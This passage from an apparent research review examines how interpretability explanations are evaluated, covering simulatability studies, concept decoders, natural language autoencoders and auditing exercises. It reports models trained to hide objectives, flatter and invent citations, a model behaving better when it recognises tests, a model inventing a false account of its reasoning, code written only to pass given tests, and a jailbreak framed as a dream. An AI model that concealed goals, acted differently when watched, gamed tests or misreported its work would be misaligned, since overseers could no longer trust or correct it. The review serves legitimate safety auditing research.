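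Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and 6% to 9% for the larger commercial models. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. The explanation misdescribed what decided the answer, and asking the second question showed this without anyone looking inside the network.

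Some of the remaining error comes from the models rather than the explanations, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Even a predictor that knew each model's usual answer would reach a normalised gain of only 78% for one Qwen model and 91% for one Gemma model. The actual scores for these two models were about 35%.

### People benefit less than models do

In a similar test with people, Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions, before and after reading its explanation of an earlier answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Some volunteers changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive but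 irrelevant detail.

Language models that did the same kind of task gained much more, about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 31 for a weaker one. Part of that gain may come from guessing more often, since the models could decline to answer. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions agreed with theirs only about 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. Many researchers nevertheless use a model in place of people because it is cheap. For example, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a model to predict another model's outputs from explanations and treats its score as an approximation of how useful the explanations are to humans.

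Models can also do well in these tests without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the answers of text classifiers. The classifiers were wrong on half of the examples, so always giving the correct label would score 50%. With only the task description and the names of the possible answers, the predictors scored above 70% on several datasets. They did the task themselves and apparently made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Explanations then added little to their scores. For a classifier that sorted biographies by profession, an explanation that linked "dentist" to words like "teeth" led to the same average score as one that linked it, unhelpfully, to words like "professor".

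An earlier remedy replaced the names of the answers with labels such as "Class 1", so that the predictor had to learn from the explanations what each label meant. Poché and colleagues tested an "explanation" that only revealed which name belonged to which label. It beat every real method, although it contained nothing about how the classifier works. They recommend including such an empty explanation as a baseline and using more examples that the classifier gets wrong.

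### Whether a helpful explanation is true

An explanation may help people predict a network by giving them information about the task. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a model answered questions about a passage, and GPT-5-mini predicted its answers to other questions about the same passage. Reading a Llama model's step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24.0 points when it predicted that model, and by 18.2 points on average when it predicted other models. About three quarters of the benefit therefore did not depend on which model produced the reasoning.

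In a similar check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The borrowed explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the original gain. But a model's own explanations were consistently better, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain, even when the borrowed ones came from stronger models. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

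The remaining advantage is better evidence than the total gain, but it does not establish that the explanation describes the computation. Suppose a model has learned to associate age with heart disease. This association could influence both its diagnoses and its explanations of them. An explanation of one diagnosis would then predict later ones without describing how the model reached the first. Hong and Roth do not claim that the explanations they tested are faithful to the model's internal process.

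An explanation that fails to help people isn't necessarily false, either. The eight-coefficient formula for apartment prices described the model exactly, yet people who saw it were worse at predicting the model's outputs. So simulatability is neither sufficient nor necessary for causal faithfulness. Researchers can still use it to rank explanations for a particular group of readers, if they test those readers and use a baseline that removes the information about the task.

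### More detail than a person can hold

If people struggle with eight coefficients, a complete account of a language model may be too much for anyone to understand. Reading OpenAI's descriptions of all the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards, would take about 21 working weeks at ten seconds per description, and the reader would still not know how the neurons work together.

The commenter who called full human understanding unattainable, in a reply to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also considers a more modest goal: people might settle for a good but inconclusive argument about one question. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this, but points to two discoveries that make it hard in practice. Later components can compensate when researchers remove an earlier one, and some attention heads push against the answer that the rest of the network favours.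 An account of one part can therefore give the wrong idea of what the whole network will do. The commenter still wants this research to continue, partly because its results are more likely to apply to future systems.

Gao, by contrast, reports that people can often fully understand the circuits in sparse networks with a day's work. A day's work tests human capacity more fairly than a few minutes with a price formula. Each circuit covers only one narrow task, though, and Gao acknowledges that randomly chosen neurons and connections in the same networks are much harder to interpret. People can also understand a large system by dividing it among themselves, as engineers do with an aircraft. But engineers design aircraft parts to interact in limited, documented ways, and nobody has imposed such limits on an ordinary trained network.

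### An assistant that reads the network

Another proposal, from the December 2025 post *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, is to train an AI assistant on a task that requires knowledge of a network's internals, such as predicting the network's behaviour from its activations. People would then get what they need to know from the assistant. The post accepts that the assistant would fully understand the network but no person would.

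Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built such a system for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion parameters. It has two parts:

1. The encoder reads the model's activation at each token and keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts, much as a sparse autoencoder does.
2. The decoder, a copy of the model with some added trainable weights, receives only these concepts and a question in English, and writes an answer.

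The encoder isn't given the question, so it has to select concepts useful for many questions. The decoder's only information about the activations is a short list of these concepts, so a person can inspect the list too. A separate automated method writes an English description of each concept.

The researchers trained the encoder and decoder together on 72 million tokens of web text. The model received 32 tokens of a passage, the encoder reduced the activations for the last 16 to concepts, and the decoder had to predict the next 16 tokens. They then trained the decoder alone to answer questions about what the model assumes about a user, such as the user's job. On questions about age and gender, which they had left out of this training, the decoder did about as well as LatentQA, a similar decoder that reads the activations directly.

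Huang and colleagues also tried it on behaviour that the model does not report:

- Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden instructions. When the request was part of a story about a dream, the decoder recognised the harmful topic 50% of the time. LatentQA and direct questions to the model all stayed below 30%.
- The researchers asked for large prime numbers and included the answer as a secret hint. When they asked the model whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to invent a clever calculation. The decoder could reveal the hint, though it did so most often when the researchers removed the bottleneck and let it read the activations directly.
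- They added a direction for a concept, such as "oceans", to the model's activations. The decoder named the concept much more often than LatentQA or the model itself did.

The bottleneck sometimes made the assistant's predictions much worse, so the version that people can inspect was not always the most accurate. For a more complicated jailbreak, the decoder identified the harmful topic more than three times as often without the bottleneck. More training narrowed the gap on several tasks, but the quality of the concepts levelled off after about 100 million tokens, and a standard sparse autoencoder with 50 active latents eventually produced better ones.

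The training task also makes it uncertain what the assistant understands. Huang and colleagues argue that an assistant that succeeds at such tasks must have learned something true about the model's internal structure. But during the first stage, the decoder predicted the real continuation of the text rather than the model's own output, so, as with probes, the information it learned to use may play no part in what the model does next.

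### When only the assistant understands

A person can read a list of concepts without learning from it what the decoder learns. In one example, the question was whether the model took the user to be male, and the relevant concepts had descriptions like "the name 'Luis' in various contexts". The decoder has learned what follows from such concepts, but a person has only the description, which may omit whatever the decoder relies on. Huang and colleagues say that the concepts would be readable by design if the decoder were human, but they trained the concepts to suit a language model, which they call a very rough proxy for a person.

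People also lose much of their ability to check the answers. The decoder often attributed the model's refusals of harmful requests to concern about legal liability, although the model itself usually mentioned the user's safety. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts mentioned legal contexts. But the same description also mentions full stops, so the concept might be active for many harmless requests too, and its activity is only weak evidence for the decoder's explanation. The decoder's explanation of a numerical error has better support. When the model said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, the decoder sometimes attributed the error to thinking of dates, and earlier researchers had corrected this error by suppressing neurons related to dates. They found that evidence by intervening on the model, not by reading the assistant's concepts.

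Someone who relies on an assistant must also know what to ask. Gao compares studying a network from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A proper debugger often reveals several wrong assumptions the programmer did not know they were making. An assistant that only answers questions may leave such assumptions in place, because they influence which questions people ask. Gao also expects people who understand why a safety method works to have a better idea of when it will stop working. A list of correct answers about today's model does not provide that understanding.

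*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* suggests rewarding assistants for how well people perform after reading their answers, with a language model standing in for the people. This would make human understanding part of the training objective. However, the model in Hong and Roth's study often disagreed with the volunteers it might have replaced, and the predictors that Poché and colleagues tested mostly ignored the explanations. An assistant trained to help a language model could therefore score well without helping anyone, so developers would still need to test it on people.

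## Whether the explanation helps to find misbehaviour

An explanation that few people can follow may still be useful if it helps someone find harmful behaviour that ordinary tests miss. Output fidelity is a poor measure of whether an explanation can do this, because fidelity scores are averaged over many inputs and harmful behaviour usually occurs on only a few of them.

### Rare failures in an average score

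Suppose a model does something harmful on one token in a million, and an explanation misses it every time. The model gives the harmful token a probability of 0.9, but with the explanation substituted the probability is only 0.00004, so each miss costs about 10 nats. The average loss rises by

10 × 0.000001 = 0.00001 nats

Ordinary reconstruction error might raise the loss by 0.1 nats, 10,000 times as much as missing the harmful behaviour does. A researcher who ranks explanations by average loss would therefore prefer one that misses the behaviour to one that captures it, as long as its ordinary error is more than 0.01% smaller. The test text may also not contain the behaviour. If the harmful tokens occur independently, a sample of a million tokens has a 37% chance of including none.

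One fix is to measure the loss on inputs chosen to bring out the behaviour, but someone has to know which inputs do so. If the behaviour occurs on one token in 100 of the chosen text, missing it adds 0.1 nats to the loss, as much as the ordinary error. Researchers could instead weight tokens by harm. A weight of 10,000 on the harmful tokens would also make missing the behaviour add about 0.1 nats, but someone has to recognise those tokens first.

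Judging explanations by their worst case avoids both requirements in principle, but nobody can check every input, so someone has to choose where to start searching. Nearly every explanation also fails badly on some token, and the worst failure may be harmless, such as one on a serial number that the network had memorised. ARC's method for estimating the probability of rare events from a network's weights needs no examples of the event, but so far it works only on random networks, and someone still has to define the event.

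Choosing the inputs is harder when models can recognise a test. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, reports that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%, though it is hard to rule out that the intervention itself caused some of the misbehaviour. An explanation that left out the misbehaviour would have predicted the unaltered model's outputs on those tests very well.

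NLAs, autoencoders that describe activations in English, suggest that models often suspect they are being tested without saying so. Anthropic found signs of this in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions while coding, on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can observe a model's suspicions directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the signs changed when they should. The signs became more common when the researchers steered the model towards the idea of being tested, and less common when they steered it away. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic made the signs less common or had no effect. The rates are therefore useful for comparing tests, though they don't measure how strongly a model suspects it is being tested.

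### The case for practical tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured its progress mainly by the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. It now considers relying on that measure a mistake. Perfect reconstruction would be excellent but is unrealistic, and the team could not say what reducing the error without eliminating it allowed anyone to do.

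The team learned more when it tried the autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted that a probe built from a few autoencoder latents would be easier to interpret and would therefore generalise better to unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Results were similarly poor on unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model). Autoencoders also failed to beat simple steering in the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The team decided to do less research on autoencoders, and doubts that reconstruction scores would ever have led it to do so.

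The same post still credits autoencoders with revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's representation of whether it can recall facts about a person. When researchers already know what they want to find, Google DeepMind recommends building a dataset for it.

From this experience the team concludes that researchers should generally choose a proxy task, which is one they can measure on today's models and where success should make them believe they are closer to their real goal. It recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting and probes, and developing new ones only if those fail. The team would also judge attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks by what they achieve on tasks, not by approximation error.

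A proxy task can still test understanding. For example, someone who claims to know why a model behaved deceptively can try to predict the smallest change to the prompt that would stop the deception. This test resembles the interventions researchers use to measure causal faithfulness, except that the change is to the input.

Under this approach, an explanation also doesn't have to cover as much. In a companion post, Google DeepMind imagines a model that inserts a security flaw into important code. To find out whether the model was scheming or merely confused, investigators need evidence about that one event. They don't need proof that the model is safe everywhere, which the team thinks interpretability is too incomplete and imprecise to provide. An explanation of one event may predict ordinary text very badly, so on this view high output fidelity isn't necessary.

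### Looking for a planted objective

The most direct proxy task is an auditing exercise. Researchers train a model to have a hidden objective or habit, and people or AI agents who don't know what it is try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known exercise in 2025, and three of the four teams succeeded. The teams had several kinds of tool, including sparse autoencoders, so we can't tell from this result alone how much the interpretability tools contributed.

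The model in that exercise had learned from invented documents about a supposed Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

Bricken and colleagues (2025) later gave the search to AI agents. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The successful autoencoder may therefore have been mainly a complicated way to search the training data for incriminating text.

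Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made such comparisons on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, four for each of 14 behaviours such as flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and inventing citations. The four versions differ in how the researchers trained the behaviour in and how they trained the model not to confess it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

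| What the agent could use besides chatting | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuations of raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Messages the model writes in the user's place, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forced openings of the model's replies, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that learned the behaviour from examples, and they lowered the success rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. Sparse autoencoders helped little on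 any kind of model.

Autoencoder features were more useful in some cases than the averages suggest. On one of the models that expressed scepticism about laws to regulate AI, the agent found this behaviour by chatting in only one of 16 attempts. When it was shown autoencoder features about regulation and criticism of governments, it asked about AI policy and succeeded in eight. But two of the tools that use only inputs and outputs led to 15 successes on the same model.

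### Agents with natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on the model with the Oxford documents. They trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on general data without those documents, and gave them to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting documented errors of reward models. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the NLA's texts for the reply, and found that they described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias.

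Without access to the training data, agents with the NLA won 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is the clearest evidence so far that an interpretability tool can help an agent do better than it would by only questioning the model, although agents with the NLA still failed most of the time.

The NLA helped agents that could search all of the training data. But agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, often found those documents almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. The NLA mostly helped agents connect an odd habit to its cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits they found.

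The researchers trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned particular biases but never the concept that linked them. An auditor of an unknown model wouldn't know what to look for, so they would have to try several layers, and training an NLA for each one is expensive.

### When reconstruction improves and usefulness doesn't

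*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) followed NLAs for Qwen3-8B through training to test whether better reconstruction always made them more useful to auditors. If it did, researchers could rank NLAs by reconstruction and skip the audits.

Some of their tests concern things the model seems to register but can't report reliably, such as a blogger's age, the period a book was written in, and the native language of someone writing in English. They asked Qwen about each using 32 differently worded prompts. With almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from an NLA's descriptions of its activations than from the original text. The NLA provided information that the researchers could not get just by asking the model.

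All the tracked scores improved during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but scores fell for identifying a book's period and for naming the technique behind a quick answer to a mathematics problem. Scores for identifying an author's age and for detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer stayed about the same. Scores for finding a secret word that the model had learned to conceal kept rising for most of training. These are averages over 12 runs, so a single unlucky run is unlikely to explain the pattern.

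Reconstruction was therefore a good guide early in training but became unreliable later. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an NLA has limited space for text, and that further training replaces details an auditor would want with details that improve the reconstruction more. Information about an author's age or the effect of a hint may also be missing from the activations, in which case no amount of training would help.

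In the final 50 steps of training, they also rewarded three NLAs for true claims about the text and penalised false ones. The claims became considerably more accurate, and the NLAs became clearly worse only at detecting concepts that the researchers had inserted into the activations. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and evasive, so the accuracy of the claims also stops being a good guide if training optimises for it for too long.

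### Planted behaviour may be too easy to find

Audits need a planted behaviour so that someone knows the right answer, but a behaviour that researchers train in quickly may leave unusually clear traces. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the training method matters. The researchers gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often.

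Interpretability tools still found the quirks much more easily in some models than in others. The success of one tool, an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations), varied greatly between training methods. A quirk was often harder to find when the researchers had worked it into the model's original training data, which is closer to how real flaws arise. It was generally much harder to find in a second model that had learned the quirk by imitating the first. The models have only about a billion parameters, but the result means that a tool's success rate partly depends on how the test model was trained.

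*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes choosing training methods that make such models more realistic, and finds that its measures of realism correlate with how easy the models are to audit. It also warns that researchers could over-optimise these measures, which are only proxies.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, avoided planted behaviour. They ran models on prompts that came mostly from real users and had an AI agent look for unexpected behaviour, then edit the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B read a short function with parameters called "max" and "min" and gave the wrong range for its results in 26 of 30 replies. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30, so the names had caused the error.

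This procedure produced many behaviours, each paired with an edit whose effect on it was known. Karvonen and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.8 the conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour substantially. In some runs, Claude could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three improved its predictions. With Gemma as the target model, the change in AUROC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was between −0.012 and +0.004 across all settings. Results were similar with a second target model and with predictors from two other companies.

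All three tools had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues explain the difference by what the tools reveal. Training a quirk into a model activates a concept unrelated to the prompt, such as a secret word, and an auditor only has to notice that it's out of place. The cause of a natural mistake is usually in the prompt. The tools' outputs included both the cause and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. The NLA's texts stated such a connection for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit changed the behaviour.

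Many researchers would reply that NLAs are for suggesting hypotheses, which other methods can then test. So Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a behaviour, including Claude's unexpected replies in Russian. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models that could not have read about the cases. In every case, the models named the cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases is a small sample, and a list of guesses doesn't show which one is right, but the NLAs were less essential to these discoveries than they had appeared.

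The negative result has limits too. Opus could read the tools' output but not intervene on the model, because intervening would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The study covered only tools that read activations, so tracing circuits might do better. Editing the prompt can also answer the study's questions, while auditors most need interpretability for questions that no such edit can answer, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested caused a behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues regard failure on the easier questions as a bad sign for the harder ones.

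### Useful without being true

A false explanation can lead people to do something that works. People who believed that bad air caused malaria drained marshes, and malaria often declined, because mosquitoes breed in standing water. Similarly, an interpretability tool could help an auditor find misbehaviour even if its explanation of the network is false.

The NLA that found the hidden motive may be a partial example. Its verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights contained knowledge of the invented Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that training the NLA led the verbalizer to express this knowledge. When the NLA's text mentioned reward-model bias, it may have described what the activation contained, or the idea may have come from the verbalizer's weights. The auditor succeeds in either case. To tell which happened, one could give the same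 verbalizer activations from a model without the hidden motive and check whether its text still mentions the bias.

True information can also fail to help. One AuditBench model cheated on programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. Autoencoder features correctly pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, agents could ask for continuations of raw text, but in two thirds of their attempts they never did. A success rate therefore depends on who uses a tool as well as on what the tool reveals, and the best tools in AuditBench don't explain the model at all. Success rates are a reasonable way to rank tools for a particular kind of investigator, but a high success rate is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to be true.

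### Whether success carries over to later models

Google DeepMind accepts that people can optimise a proxy task too hard. Its example is a lie detector that works only when a model admits in its reasoning that it's about to lie. Such a detector could score very well on a benchmark and miss every strategic deception. The team recommends asking regularly how the proxy might diverge from the real goal, and replacing the proxy when it does.

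Tests can also become outdated as models improve. The tests of what Qwen3-8B registers but can't report would not work on Claude Opus 4.8, because it is much better at identifying a book's period or a writer's native language from reading the text. Success may not carry over even between models of the same size. In AuditBench, tools that helped on the easier models often did harm on the harder ones.

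Someone who prefers to judge explanations by their usefulness can reply that fidelity has the same problem. An autoencoder that reconstructs a current model's activations well on ordinary text may do badly on the next model or in an unusual situation. It is also unclear how much reducing the loss by 0.1 nats improves safety, while finding a planted objective at least resembles the work that auditors need to do.

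This reply is convincing against average loss but less so against causal tests. If a tool attributes a hidden motive to a new model, the tool's earlier success rate is some reason to investigate, but confirming the motive still requires an intervention or other evidence about that model.

### Anticipating failures

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability should reveal failures before any test does. To do this, they say, interpretability claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if it could fail a specific test, reproducible if it stays the same across repeated analyses and holds on unfamiliar inputs, and predictive if it implies what the model will do in untested conditions.

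Their example is a translation model that turns "the doctor" into the masculine "el doctor" in Spanish. Suppose every doctor in the training data is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that leads to the masculine form could then represent either "doctor" or "male". Both readings fit all the data, but they imply different things about a female doctor. If the neuron represents "doctor", the model is likely to get her gender wrong. Researchers who noticed that the model's representations of gender and profession were entangled could write test sentences about female doctors, even if nobody had reported such a bias.

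This would suggest where to look, which the repairs to average loss did not. But the translation example is hypothetical, and Lee and colleagues concede that none of the four families of methods they assess currently meets all three requirements. They rate sparse autoencoders as not reproducible and only possibly falsifiable or predictive. They rate probes somewhat higher because probes are reproducible.

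In a small real example, OpenAI researchers studied a circuit for closing Python lists and used it to correctly predict errors on very long nested lists. Such lists are rare in ordinary code, so the errors would barely have affected an average over ordinary code. Nobody has yet predicted a dangerous behaviour of a large model in this way.

A successful forecast based on an explanation should still be compared with forecasts made without one. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the results of thousands of prompt edits, and it learned to predict how new edits would change its own behaviour. It did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversations. A different model trained on the same results predicted Qwen's behaviour equally well, so Qwen's success was not evidence that it had special access to its own workings. An explanation adds something if it leads researchers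 to failures that predictors without one miss.
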